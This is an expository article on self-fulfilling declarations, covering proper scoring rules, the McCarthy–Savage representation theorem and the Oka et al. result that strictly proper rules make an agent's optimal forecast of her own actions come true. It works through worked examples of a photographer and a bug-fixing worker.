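# Self-fulfilling declarations: paying an agent to forecast her own actions

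## Paying for honest forecasts, and the problem of a forecaster who controls the outcome

A self-fulfilling declaration is a forecast that a person makes of her own actions and then has no reason to depart from. She states how likely she is to take each of several actions, and someone pays her according to what she stated and what she then does. The payments are designed so that, when she acts in her own interest, she takes each action with the probability she stated. Economists and computer scientists study these declarations as part of the theory of incentives. Much of the mathematics comes from the older problem of how to reward a weather forecaster so that she gains nothing by misreporting her probabilities.

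Suppose a firm needs a worker to photograph a place tomorrow and wants to know whether she will do it by day or at night. Her preference depends on the weather, so she gives a 90% chance of day and a 10% chance of night. The firm will plan around her forecast and offers her a bonus for accuracy. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) starts from this crowdsourcing example. Electricity suppliers and companies that run shuttle buses to big events are in a similar position. They could hold less capacity in reserve if customers forecast their own demand well, but customers will probably not bother unless they are paid.

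The problem is that the worker decides when to leave. Unlike a meteorologist with a bonus for accuracy, who can only improve her forecast, the worker can also change the outcome. Researchers call the firm the principal and the worker the agent, and the probabilities she states are her declaration.

### Scoring rules

The meteorologist's case is simpler, and the worker's builds on it. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a declaration and an outcome into a payment. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules* by Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), the principal publishes the rule, the forecaster reports her belief, the outcome occurs, and the principal pays what the formula gives. The forecaster's declaration π states a probability πᵢ for each outcome i, and she receives rᵢ(π) if i happens. If her true belief is q, she expects to receive Σ qᵢ rᵢ(π), the average of the possible payments weighted by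 that belief.

Paying a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened, such as 70 cents if she said 70% and it rained, rewards her for exaggerating. If she believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so, she expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cents. If she claims to be certain of rain, she expects 70 cents. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove the same failure for forecasts of continuous quantities and remark on the formula's "intuitive appeal".

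The quadratic rule corrects the fault by including a deduction. The payment is 2πᵢ − Σ πₖ², where the sum runs over all outcomes, and the deduction grows as the forecaster concentrates her probability on fewer of them. The same forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If she declares 70%, the deduction is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so she receives 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry. Her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. If she declares 90%, the payments become 0.98 and −0.62, and her expected payment falls to 0.50. Declaring certainty of rain lowers it to 0.40. Understating her belief also reduces her expected payment, which is 0.50 if she declares 50%.

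A scoring rule is *proper* if no declaration ever gives a forecaster a higher expected reward than her true belief does, whatever that belief is:

Σ qᵢ rᵢ(q) ≥ Σ qᵢ rᵢ(π) for every q and every π.

A payment rule is *strictly proper* if every false declaration has a lower expected payment than the true one. The distinction matters because even a flat fee is proper. As Border points out in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, someone who receives ten dollars whatever she says loses nothing by being honest or by inventing a number.

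The left-hand side of the inequality is the expected reward of someone who declares what she believes. We call this the honest expected score and write it G(q). The table lists the three standard rules, the G for each, and the expected reward of the forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain.

| Rule | Payment if outcome i happens | Honest expected score G(π) | She declares 70% | She declares 90% |
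|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2πᵢ − Σ πₖ² | Σ πₖ² | 0.580 | 0.500 |
| Spherical | πᵢ / √(Σ πₖ²) | √(Σ πₖ²) | 0.762 | 0.729 |
| Logarithmic | ln πᵢ | Σ πₖ ln πₖ | −0.611 | −0.765 |

The levels in the last two columns are not comparable between rows. A principal can multiply any of these rules by a positive number, or add a constant, and it stays strictly proper, so the size of the bonus is a free choice. Oka and colleagues, for instance, add 1 to the quadratic rule, so that no payment is negative, and multiply the result by a factor α. (They call α the maximum payment. That is right for their spherical rule, but the quadratic one in this form runs up to 2α.)

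The logarithmic and quadratic rules penalize different things. Under the logarithmic rule, only the probability given to the actual outcome counts. With three possible outcomes, a forecaster who gave 50% to the one that happened receives the same amount whether she put the other 50% on one rival or split it evenly between two. Under the quadratic rule, she receives 0.5 if she put it on one rival and 0.625 if she split it. The logarithmic rule also has no limit on losses, so a forecaster who declares an outcome impossible and then sees it happen owes an infinite sum, which no firm can collect. The quadratic rule penalizes errors less severely, and small errors very little. Its expected loss from a false declaration is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities, so with two possible outcomes, a forecaster who declares 72% when she believes 70% expects to lose 0.0008.

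Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with proposing the quadratic rule in 1950 and showing that a forecaster could not game it. Border repeats this usual attribution but says Brier's argument is hard to follow. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, and the spherical rule came from psychology in the 1960s. Today the forecasting website Good Judgment Open evaluates its participants with Brier's rule, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. Statisticians often reverse the sign of the score and minimize it as a penalty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues mention in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed, is also the loss that developers use to train large language models.

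### The curve behind every proper rule

All three rules, like every other proper rule, come from one construction, which can be drawn when there are two outcomes. The horizontal axis shows the probability of rain, from 0 to 1, the vertical axis shows money, and G is a bowl-shaped curve. When the forecaster declares a probability, the tangent to G at that probability sets her payments. The tangent's height at probability 1 is her payment if it rains, and its height at probability 0 is her payment if it stays dry. If she believes the probability of rain is q, her expected reward from this declaration is the tangent's height at q, because a weighted average of the two payments lies on the straight line that joins them.

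For the quadratic rule, the curve is G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which falls from 1 to 0.5 in the middle and rises back to 1. The tangent for a declaration of 90% touches the curve at a height of 0.82 and has a slope of 1.6. It reaches 0.98 at the right-hand edge and −0.62 at the left, which are the two payments worked out earlier. At 70%, the tangent is at 0.50 and the curve is at 0.58, so the exaggeration costs her 0.08. No declaration could earn her more than the honest one, because a bowl-shaped curve never falls below its tangents.

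Mathematicians call such a curve convex: a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. If the line lies wholly above the curve between those points, the curve is strictly convex and has no straight stretches. The representation theorem, in the version that Gneiting and Raftery attribute to John McCarthy and Leonard Savage, is that a scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function G such that

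rᵢ(π) = G(π) + G′ᵢ(π) − Σ πₖ G′ₖ(π),

and strictly proper exactly when that G is strictly convex. Here G′(π) is the slope of G at the declaration, with one component for each outcome; where G has a corner, any slope that keeps the line below the curve will do. (The theorem covers rules with finite payments, apart from a payment of minus infinity for an outcome that the forecaster declared impossible, which the logarithmic rule needs.) With two outcomes the formula reduces to the drawing: G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if it rains and G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not.

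The drawing already proves one direction, that paying by the tangents to a convex curve makes honesty best. Conversely, under any proper rule, each possible declaration gives a straight line, the expected reward as a function of belief. Since honesty does at least as well as any other declaration, the honest expected score at each belief is the height of the topmost line there. The upper edge of a family of straight lines is always convex, so the honest expected score is a convex function of belief. Border calls the proof "surprisingly easy". McCarthy, better known as the designer of the Lisp programming language, had published the result in 1956 without a proof.

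Where G is straight, a rule is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose the principal pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster declared more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. Then G is a V, with straight arms and its point at 50%. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects 0.70 whether she declares 51%, 70% or 99%, because all three declarations share one tangent. A principal who likes such a rule for other reasons can make it strictly proper by mixing in a small amount of any strictly proper rule, as Li and colleagues note.

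### What the classical results take for granted

These results assume that the forecaster cares only about her expected reward, so she values a gamble between 0.98 and −0.62 at its average. A forecaster who dislikes risk may misstate her probabilities to make her income steadier. Oka and colleagues state two further conditions under which any proper scoring rule gives her the right incentive: the outcome affects her only through the reward, and she cannot control it.

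The condition about outside stakes can be relaxed. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that adding an amount that depends only on the outcome to a scoring rule doesn't change which declaration is best. If rain adds a hundred dollars to the value of a farmer's crop, she gains that money when it rains, whatever she forecast, so her best declaration is still the honest one as long as she cares only about expected money. An outside stake does harm when the declaration influences a decision that the forecaster cares about. Oka and colleagues cite work by Craig Boutilier on this problem and give the example of pharmaceutical companies, which profit if a government stockpiles influenza medicine and so have a motive to forecast a bad season. A stake also does harm when the forecaster can influence the event herself.

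So honest forecasting depends mostly on the condition that the forecaster cannot influence what happens. She can influence it through other people, as when a published forecast of a bank run sends depositors to the bank, or through her own acts, as in the worker's case. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) study an example of the second kind from software engineering in *Predicting Your Own Effort*. A company wants to know when tasks such as bug fixes will be complete. The worker has information about how long hers will take, but she also controls how hard she works. They assume that she cannot finish sooner than her best effort allows, but can always take longer.

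Suppose a worker doing her best is equally likely to fix a bug in two hours or six. If she declares these odds and does her best, the quadratic rule gives her 0.5 in either case. She cannot fix a hard bug any faster, but she can delay handing in an easy fix. Suppose she declares six hours with certainty and the bug turns out to be easy. She would receive −1 for handing in the fix at once and 1 for waiting until the sixth hour, so if she cares only about the reward, she waits. By making a 50% event certain, she doubles her reward. The company gets a perfect forecast but waits six hours for every fix, instead of four on average.

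The same manoeuvre also works under other rules, raising her reward from 0.71 to 1 under the spherical rule and from −0.69 to 0 under the logarithmic rule. Strict convexity guarantees a similar gain under every strictly proper rule. The straight line between the ends of the curve lies above every point in between, so at least one of the two certainties is worth more to her than any honest uncertainty. The curve's tilt determines which one. A principal can change the tilt by adding a payment that depends only on the outcome, and so has some influence over which outcome she chooses.

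The payments can disturb her forecast even if she plans no manoeuvre. Suppose the photographer has no preference between day and night and means to settle it by a draw that favours day 70% of the time. She sincerely declares 70%. The quadratic rule now pays her 0.82 for going by day and 0.02 for going at night, so she no longer has a reason to make the draw. She goes by day, and the payment has made her forecast wrong, though it was honest when she made it.

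When a forecaster controls the outcome, her employer has to ask separately whether the forecast is accurate and whether the action is a good one. A meteorologist's employer never has to separate these questions. The forecast is accurate if the agent's actions, once the payments are in place, follow the probabilities she declared. The slow bug fixer meets this standard but does the job badly, while a colleague who fixes everything as fast as she can may still declare the first number that comes into her head. Bacon and colleagues want both accuracy and best effort, and they measure effort by the company's interest in an early finish. Oka and colleagues put accuracy first and accept that the reward may draw the worker away from what she would otherwise have chosen. They measure the loss to the worker by the value the action would have had for her without the reward.

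## What makes a declaration self-fulfilling

Whether the photographer acts as she forecast depends on what she would like to do, what she learns before acting, and how much the payments change her mind. Oka and colleagues include all three in a two-day model. The agent makes her declaration on the first day. On the second day, she learns what the weather is and then acts.

### The model

The agent takes exactly one of m possible actions. In the photography example there are two, going by day and going at night. Exactly one of n scenarios also occurs, and she cannot control which. In the example, the scenarios are sunny, cloudy and rainy weather. She knows the probability pⱼ of each scenario j, which Oka and colleagues set at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

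The gross utility gᵢⱼ is what action i is worth to her in scenario j, before any reward. She prefers to work by day when it is sunny and at night when it rains, and has no preference when it is cloudy:

| | Sunny (0.7) | Cloudy (0.2) | Rainy (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

A strategy, S, is a plan for every scenario. It gives the probability sᵢⱼ that she takes action i if scenario j occurs. Suppose she plans to go by day if it is sunny, toss a coin if it is cloudy, and go at night if it rains. The probability that she goes by day is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8. Repeating this for every action gives the distribution her strategy induces, written Sp, which here is (0.8, 0.2) with day first. Most of the uncertainty in this forecast comes from the weather. Even an agent who knows exactly what she will do in each scenario has to forecast in probabilities,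 because she does not yet know which scenario will occur.

Her declaration π fixes a list of rewards r(π), one for each action. The agent is risk neutral and simply adds the reward to her gross utility, so the total she expects is

u(S, π) = Σⱼ pⱼ Σᵢ sᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ + Sp · r(π).

The double sum is her expected gross utility, and the last term is her expected reward. The reward depends on what she declared and what she does, not on the weather, so two strategies that induce the same distribution of actions earn the same expected reward, even if one makes much worse use of the weather. If the photographer ignored the weather and went by day with probability 0.8, her expected reward would match that of the coin-tossing plan, but her expected gross utility would fall from 8.8 to 6.76.

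The principal first publishes the reward function. Today the agent uses this function, her gross utilities and the scenario probabilities to work out her declaration, and submits it. Tomorrow she learns the scenario. She cannot then revise her declaration, but she can choose any action, and she collects the reward for it. The principal does not need to know her utilities or observe the scenario. He sees a single action, which cannot show whether 80% was the right figure, but he can pay her without knowing whether it was.

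### Truthful, self-fulfilling and optimal

A declaration is truthful if it equals the distribution induced by the agent's planned strategy, that is, if Sp = π. This is a weak requirement, because she can make any declaration truthful by planning to ignore the weather and choose her action at random with the declared probabilities.

A self-fulfilling declaration needs a plan that she will still want to carry out. Oka and colleagues call π self-fulfilling if some strategy S is truthful with it and also satisfies, for every scenario j and every alternative s′ⱼ,

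gⱼ · sⱼ + r(π) · sⱼ ≥ gⱼ · s′ⱼ + r(π) · s′ⱼ.

Here sⱼ is what the strategy prescribes in scenario j, and gⱼ lists the gross utilities in that scenario. The left side is what she gets by following the plan, and the right side is what she would get by doing something else after the weather is known, with the rewards already fixed.

To check the inequality, it is enough to add each action's reward to its gross utility in each scenario and see whether the strategy uses only the actions with the highest total. Comparing single actions is sufficient because a random mix of actions is worth the average of what those actions are worth, so it can never beat the best one. A strategy that randomizes therefore passes only if the actions it mixes are tied for the highest total.

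The coin-tossing photographer fails this check. Suppose the principal uses the spherical rule, scaled so that it pays at most α = 5. She declares (0.8, 0.2), which is truthful given her plan, and the rule sets a reward of 4.85 for day and 1.21 for night. If tomorrow is cloudy, going by day is worth 5 + 4.85 = 9.85 and going at night is worth 5 + 1.21 = 6.21. She therefore goes by day instead of tossing the coin, which makes the true probability of a daytime photograph 90%, not the 80% she declared.

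Suppose instead that she plans from the start to go by day when it is cloudy, and declares (0.9, 0.1). The rewards become 4.97 for day and 0.55 for night. On a sunny day, the totals are 14.97 for day and 0.55 for night, so she goes by day. On a cloudy day, they are 9.97 and 5.55, so she goes by day again. On a rainy day, they are 4.97 and 8.55, so she goes at night. She does what she planned in all three cases, so the declaration is both truthful and self-fulfilling.

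No other declaration is self-fulfilling at α = 5. The two rewards cannot differ by more than 5, which is too little to overturn a preference worth 10 in the sun or 8 in the rain. She will therefore go by day when it is sunny and at night when it rains, whatever she declares. This means an accurate declaration must give day at least 70%. Any such declaration makes the reward for day larger, so she also goes by day when it is cloudy.

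A declaration is optimal if it brings her the highest expected total, given that she then acts in her own interest. In symbols, it maximizes the largest value of u(S, π) that any strategy can achieve. In this example, (0.9, 0.1) is also optimal, with a total of 13.33. Declaring (0.8, 0.2) yields 13.29 if she then goes by day when it is cloudy, and 12.92 if she tosses the coin instead. She could also claim to be certain of going by day and then go at night whenever it rains, which would yield 13.30, only 0.03 less than the honest declaration.

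If the reward function is badly chosen, an optimal declaration may not be self-fulfilling. Suppose the principal pays a flat fee of 5. The photographer then follows her own preferences tomorrow and expects 13.8 whatever she says today. "Always night" is as good for her as any other declaration, so it is optimal even though it is false. Strictly proper scoring rules are the reward functions that rule this out for every agent, as the next section proves.

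### Several self-fulfilling declarations at once

The separation also occurs in the opposite direction, where even a strictly proper rule does not prevent it. With the same photographer, weather and spherical rule, but with α raised to 9, three declarations are self-fulfilling. Each weather column in the table gives her total for going by day and then for going at night, once the rewards are fixed.

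| Declaration (day, night) | Rewards | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 8.94, 0.99 | 18.94 or 0.99 | 13.94 or 5.99 | 8.94 or 8.99 | 16.9498 |
| (0.904, 0.096) | 8.95, 0.95 | 18.95 or 0.95 | 13.95 or 5.95 | 8.95 or 8.95 | 16.9497 |
| (1, 0) | 9, 0 | 19 or 0 | 14 or 5 | 9 or 8 | 17 |

All three lead her to go by day when it is sunny or cloudy, and they differ only in what she does when it rains. After declaring (0.9, 0.1), going at night is better for her by 0.05 when it rains, so she goes at night, as planned. After declaring (1, 0), she would get 9 for going by day and 8 for going at night, so she goes by day even in the rain, again as planned.

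In the middle row, she chooses at random when it rains, so day and night must be equally good for her then. This requires the reward for day to exceed the reward for night by exactly 8, the amount by which she prefers going by night in the rain. That happens when she declares about a 90.4% chance of day. For the declaration to be accurate, she has to go by day on about 4% of rainy days. But once she has made the declaration, she has no reason to hit that percentage, since any other way of choosing in the rain would be worth just as much to her. The declaration satisfies the definition, which requires only that no alternative be better, but a principal should not put much trust in it.

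Several declarations can come true because the declaration changes the rewards. As she gives day a higher probability, her reward for choosing day rises and her reward for choosing night falls. At (0.9, 0.1) the gap between the rewards is 7.95, just short of what she needs to give up a rainy night. At (1, 0) the gap is 9, which is more than enough. So her best choice in the rain depends on what she declared the day before, and that choice makes either declaration come true.

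Only (1, 0) is optimal, but an agent who has settled on (0.9, 0.1) could easily miss it. If she keeps that declaration and goes by day in the rain, her expected total falls from 16.950 to 16.945. If she keeps her plan for the rain and declares that she is certain to go by day, it falls to 16.9. Either change alone makes her worse off, and she reaches 17 only by making both. Testing whether a declaration is self-fulfilling means looking for a better action with the rewards held fixed, so it doesn't involve comparing one declaration with another.

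At higher rewards, a much worse declaration is also self-fulfilling. If the photographer declares that she will certainly go at night, the rule pays α for night and nothing for day. She already prefers night when it rains, and the reward makes her choose night when it is cloudy. On a sunny day, she compares α with the 10 that daylight is worth to her. At α = 10 she is indifferent, which satisfies the definition, and above 10 she strictly prefers night. "Always night" is therefore self-fulfilling when α is at least 10, even though she expects sun seven days out of ten and likes working in it. Her expected total is 1.8 + α, against 8 + α for "always day". With α = 12, that is 13.8 instead of 20. Once she has declared "always night", she can't gain by going out in the sun, because that would bring her only 10, less than the 12 she gets for going at night.

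(At α = 10 the declaration (0.9, 0.1) is no longer self-fulfilling. The gap between its rewards has grown to 8.83, and she would go by day in the rain.)

An agent with no preferences of her own has three self-fulfilling declarations, however small the reward. She can declare day with certainty or night with certainty and collect α either way. She can also declare 50% for each. Both actions then pay 0.71α, so she may as well toss a fair coin. All three forecasts are accurate, but she has good reason to avoid the last because it pays less.

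If the principal needs daylight photographs, a worker who always comes at night is like the slow bug fixer, because her work is no use to him even though her forecast is accurate.

### Prophecies, promises and unpaid talk

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true, and illustrated it with a bank run, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). Later work on forecasting drops the requirement that the belief start out false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses "self-fulfilling" for a forecast that causes itself to be correct, and Oesterheld and colleagues use it for a prediction that equals what the expert believes, given that she has made it. The photographer's declaration fits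 these later definitions quite well, but it works only through the payments she will receive, whereas the forecasts in that literature can also change what other people do.

A binding promise also connects a statement to a later act, but it does so by taking away the speaker's choice. If the photographer had signed an enforceable contract to toss a coin in cloudy weather, she would have to toss it, even though going by day was worth 9.85 to her and going at night only 6.21. A declaration leaves her free to go by day, so it can be self-fulfilling only if she would choose what it implies.

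The photographer would gain nothing from being able to commit to a plan. Once her declaration has fixed the rewards, her expected total is an average of what she gets in each kind of weather, so the best plan in advance is to take the best action in each, and she has no reason to depart from it when the weather arrives. The principal, however, might gain from a contract. At α = 5, no declaration will bring the photographer out on a rainy day, but a contract could require her to come.

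Unpaid talk comes closer to a self-fulfilling declaration, because it doesn't bind the speaker but may still change what she wants to do. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, study messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. They call a message about one's own plans *self-committing* when, "if believed, it creates incentives for the speaker to fulfill it". For example, if a speaker tells a friend which restaurant she is going to and expects to be believed, she will want to go there because her friend will be there.

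This mechanism requires belief, which can be hard to obtain. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game that the game theorist Robert Aumann used to show why. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing.

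But Artemis would like Calliope to hunt stag in any case. If Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when Calliope doesn't. She would therefore make the same announcement whatever she planned, and Aumann concluded that it conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signaling* if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true, and this one is not. They agree that the argument has force but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal.

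Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement on students in Barcelona, who played for money. One player in each pair marked her intended move on a slip of paper, and then both players moved. In three versions of the stag hunt, players announced the equivalent of stag on 95% of the slips, and after 282 of those 315 announcements both players chose it. Without messages, players chose it only 29% to 40% of the time. The control was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Players announced cooperation on 79% of the slips in that game, but only about one in ten of those who did so then cooperated. Messages therefore helped mainly when the sender had a reason to follow through if believed.

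The payment gives the photographer that reason whether or not anyone believes her. Even if the principal never read her forecast, her incentives tomorrow would be the same as long as he still paid by the formula. She also has no interest in being believed, because the model of Oka and colleagues assumes that nothing the principal does with the forecast affects her utility. Artemis's motive for a false announcement, by contrast, was its effect on Calliope.

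Whether a speaker chooses her move before or after her message matters for unpaid talk, but not for a paid declaration. Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that Aumann's objection is compelling if the speaker chooses her move first, and much less clear if the message comes first. When Charness made senders choose their moves first, they behaved more as Aumann expected. Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, find the same difference in theory. In their model, where listeners believe a speaker whenever it makes sense to, talk about intentions leads both hunters to the stag, but talk about a move already made doesn't help them. A photographer paid by a strictly proper rule could fix her strategy before declaring anything and would still earn the most by declaring the distribution that strategy induces.

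Another difference is that an agent paid by a scoring rule can announce probabilities, while Schlag and Vida allow a player only to announce one action or to be vague about several. In their view, people don't talk about their intentions in probabilities, and a listener could not check such a statement afterwards. The paid agent can announce a 90% chance of day because the rule attaches a payment to each action, so the principal needs to observe only the action.

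### Mechanisms with similar names

Two other ideas in economics have names that are easily confused with this one. *Self-Fulfilling Mechanisms and Rational Expectations* (Forges and Minelli, 1994) considers several players who each have private information. A mechanism assigns every player an action in each state of the world, and their actions together produce a public signal, such as a set of market prices. The mechanism is self-fulfilling if no player wants to deviate from her assigned action even after learning from the signal. The players declare nothing about their own behaviour, and the requirement concerns what they learn from one another.

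In a "self-confirming" mechanism, the designer's beliefs have to fit the facts. *Stable Mechanisms* (Feng and Liu, 2026), first circulated as *Self-Confirming Mechanisms*, studies a designer who does not know how the participants' private characteristics are distributed and has to infer it from their responses. Feng and Liu call a mechanism stable if it is best for the designer under at least one belief that fits the data the mechanism generates. The idea is related to self-confirming equilibrium, an older game theory concept in which each player acts on beliefs that nothing she observes contradicts.

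Suppose a shop charges $10 for an item and half of its visitors buy. The owner believes that the buyers would pay at most $10 and the other visitors nothing. If so, $10 is the best price, and the sales figures match his belief exactly. In fact, every buyer would have paid $20. The owner never finds out, because at a price of $10 he learns only whether each visitor values the item at $10 or more. Feng and Liu also propose a stricter test, which requires the mechanism to remain stable when a little of the truth is revealed. In the monopoly case, this test rules out every fixed price where a small change would raise revenue, including the $10 price here. A price can still pass if only a large change would raise revenue.

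The shopkeeper's $10 price and the photographer's declaration of "always night" are both poor choices that their own consequences don't contradict, but for different reasons. The shopkeeper lacks information that his price prevents him from collecting. The photographer knows her utilities, the odds of each kind of weather and the reward function before she declares, so she could work out that "always day" would pay her more.

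## Which reward functions make the best declaration self-fulfilling

A self-fulfilling declaration, such as "always night", can be a poor choice for the agent. The declaration that pays her best can also be false, as under a flat fee. The principal wants the declaration that pays her best to be self-fulfilling. He can't tell her what to declare because he doesn't know her utilities, but he can expect her to look for the declaration that pays best. Oka and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule this declaration is self-fulfilling for every agent, and that every other reward function fails for at least one agent.

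### Why a strictly proper rule is enough

The agent chooses a strategy and a declaration together, and the value of each depends on the other. The proof begins by holding the strategy S fixed. Her expected gross utility depends only on S, so it is the same whatever she declares, and it cancels when she compares the truthful declaration Sp with some other declaration π:

u(S, Sp) − u(S, π) = Sp · r(Sp) − Sp · r(π).

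Under a strictly proper rule, the right-hand side is positive for every π other than Sp. An agent whose strategy is fixed is therefore like the meteorologist, with Sp in place of a belief about the weather, and she does best only by declaring truthfully. Suppose the photographer plans to toss a coin in cloudy weather, which induces (0.8, 0.2). If she does toss the coin, then under the spherical rule with α = 5 she expects 12.92 from declaring (0.8, 0.2), 12.89 from declaring (0.9, 0.1) and 12.80 from declaring (1, 0).

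Let π* be an optimal declaration, and let S* be a strategy that earns her the most after she declares π*. If π* differed from S*p, the distribution that S* induces, she could earn more by keeping S* and declaring S*p instead. This would contradict the optimality of π*, so π* must be truthful.

We still have to show that she will follow S* when the scenario arrives. Suppose that, with the rewards fixed at r(π*), some other action in scenario j would bring her d more than the planned one. If she had planned that action for scenario j and kept the rest of S*, her expected total under the same declaration would have been higher by pⱼd, which again contradicts the choice of S*. So no such action exists, and π* is self-fulfilling.

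This last step requires pⱼ to be above zero, which Oka and colleagues do not mention. In a scenario that never occurs, a better action adds nothing to her expected total, so an optimal strategy might include a bad action there. The gap is harmless because she can write the best action into her plan for every impossible scenario without changing the induced distribution.

The principal also doesn't need to know the agent's utilities, because they cancel in the first step. The agent does need to know the scenario probabilities. If she is wrong about the chance of rain, her declaration will match what she expects to do but may not match what she actually does.

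### Why an optimal declaration leaves no ties

A declaration can be self-fulfilling even when several actions tie for best. One of the photographer's declarations in the previous section came true only if she went by day on about 4% of rainy days, and she had no reason to hit that figure. An optimal declaration under a strictly proper rule never depends on such luck, because it leaves her a single best action in every scenario that can occur. This follows from a small extension of the argument Oka and colleagues use to show that randomizing never helps the agent.

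Suppose two actions tied for best in some scenario of positive probability. Her strategy takes at least one of them with probability less than one, so she could switch to always taking that action in that scenario. Because the actions are tied, the switch leaves her expected reward under her original declaration unchanged. But it changes the distribution she induces, so that declaration is now false, and by the inequality above she would earn strictly more by declaring the new distribution. The original declaration was therefore not optimal.

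With the quadratic rule multiplied by 5, a photographer who declares (0.9, 0.1) is rewarded 4.9 for going by day and −3.1 for going at night. In the rain, going by day is worth 0 + 4.9 = 4.9 and going at night is worth 8 − 3.1 = 4.9, so she is indifferent. The declaration is self-fulfilling if she goes at night whenever it rains, and her expected total is 12.9. She would expect the same total if she went by day in the rain, but then she would always go by day and could raise her total to 13 by declaring (1, 0). Her rewards would then be 5 for day and −5 for night, so in the rain she would prefer going by day, worth 5, to going at night, worth 3.

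The same comparison gives a minimum for how much she loses by breaking her word. Under the quadratic rule multiplied by α, switching from one action to another in scenario j changes two entries of her distribution by pⱼ each, and correcting the declaration afterwards gains her 2αpⱼ². At an optimal declaration, the switch and the correction together cannot leave her better off, so the switch alone must lose her at least 2αpⱼ² in expectation, or 2αpⱼ once the scenario has occurred. In the example, she must lose at least 1 by switching when it rains, and she actually loses 2. This minimum is small for unlikely scenarios and grows with the size of the bonus.

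An agent may still be indifferent before she declares. If she has no preference between day and night, she does equally well by declaring either with certainty, but once she has declared one, only that action earns the bonus.

### A natural rule that fails

Suppose the firm pays the photographer 5 times the probability she gave to whatever she does. This linear rule rewards a weather forecaster for exaggerating, as the opening section showed, and the photographer can exploit it in the same way when she predicts her own actions. The table compares the linear rule with the quadratic rule, also multiplied by 5. In every row she goes by day when it is sunny or cloudy, so only her choice when it rains matters.

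| Rule | Declaration (day, night) | Rewards | Day or night in the rain | What she does in the rain | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (0.9, 0.1) | 4.5, 0.5 | 4.5 or 8.5 | Goes at night | 12.9 |
| Linear | (1, 0) | 5, 0 | 5 or 8 | Goes at night | 13.3 |
| Quadratic | (0.9, 0.1) | 4.9, −3.1 | 4.9 or 4.9 | Either | 12.9 |
| Quadratic | (1, 0) | 5, −5 | 5 or 3 | Goes by day | 13 |

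Under the linear rule, (0.9, 0.1) is self-fulfilling, but she does better by 0.4 if she declares (1, 0) and then goes at night whenever it rains. The firm hears that she will certainly come by day, and one day in ten she does not. Under the quadratic rule she also declares (1, 0), but she keeps to it. (She comes by day even in the rain, which she would not have done unpaid. The next section takes up this effect.)

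Both rules have the same honest expected score, 5 Σ πᵢ², so someone who declares 90% and acts accordingly expects a reward of 4.1 under either. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) points out the same coincidence between the Brier score and the absolute error, which is an improper rule. So a convex curve for the honest expected score is not enough. The payments must also come from the tangents to that curve, and those of the linear rule do not. If the photographer declares that she is certain not to take a night photograph and then takes one, she pays 5 under the quadratic rule but only goes without a reward under the linear rule.

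### Why every other rule fails for someone

The linear rule fails for this photographer. To prove that only strictly proper rules work, Oka and colleagues must show that every other rule fails for some agent. They do this by constructing an agent whose actions the reward cannot influence.

If a rule is not strictly proper, there is a distribution q and a false report whose expected reward, for someone who believes q, is at least that of the truth. Suppose there is one scenario for each action, and scenario i occurs with probability qᵢ. In scenario i, action i is worth C to the agent and every other action is worth nothing. If all rewards lie between 0 and α, and C is greater than α, she takes action i exactly when scenario i occurs, whatever she declared.

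Whatever she declares, her distribution of actions is therefore q and her expected gross utility is C. Her declaration π affects only her expected reward, q · r(π), so she faces the same problem as a meteorologist with belief q who is forecasting an external event. Since some false report does at least as well as q, at least one of her optimal declarations is false. That declaration cannot be self-fulfilling, because her actions still follow q.

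This proof relies on the cap on rewards but doesn't need a lower limit, as long as honesty has a finite expected reward. The logarithmic rule has no lower limit, so an agent who has declared an action impossible faces an infinite loss if she takes it, and no value of C could make her indifferent to the reward. But an agent whose declaration deters her from the matching action in some scenario still loses C whenever that scenario occurs. If C is large enough, no reward below the cap can make up for this loss, so she will avoid such declarations.

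The proof also assumes that an optimal declaration exists. Suppose the principal paid 1/πᵢ for action i, and nothing for an action declared impossible. An agent who meant to go by day would earn 10 by declaring a 10% chance of it and 100 by declaring 1%, and she could always earn more by declaring a smaller positive chance. No agent would have an optimal declaration, so the claim that all optimal declarations are self-fulfilling would be vacuously true. Brehmer and Gneiting describe a similar failure in statistics. If a forecaster states a mean and a variance, and her penalty is the squared error divided by the stated variance, she can always lower the penalty by stating a larger variance.

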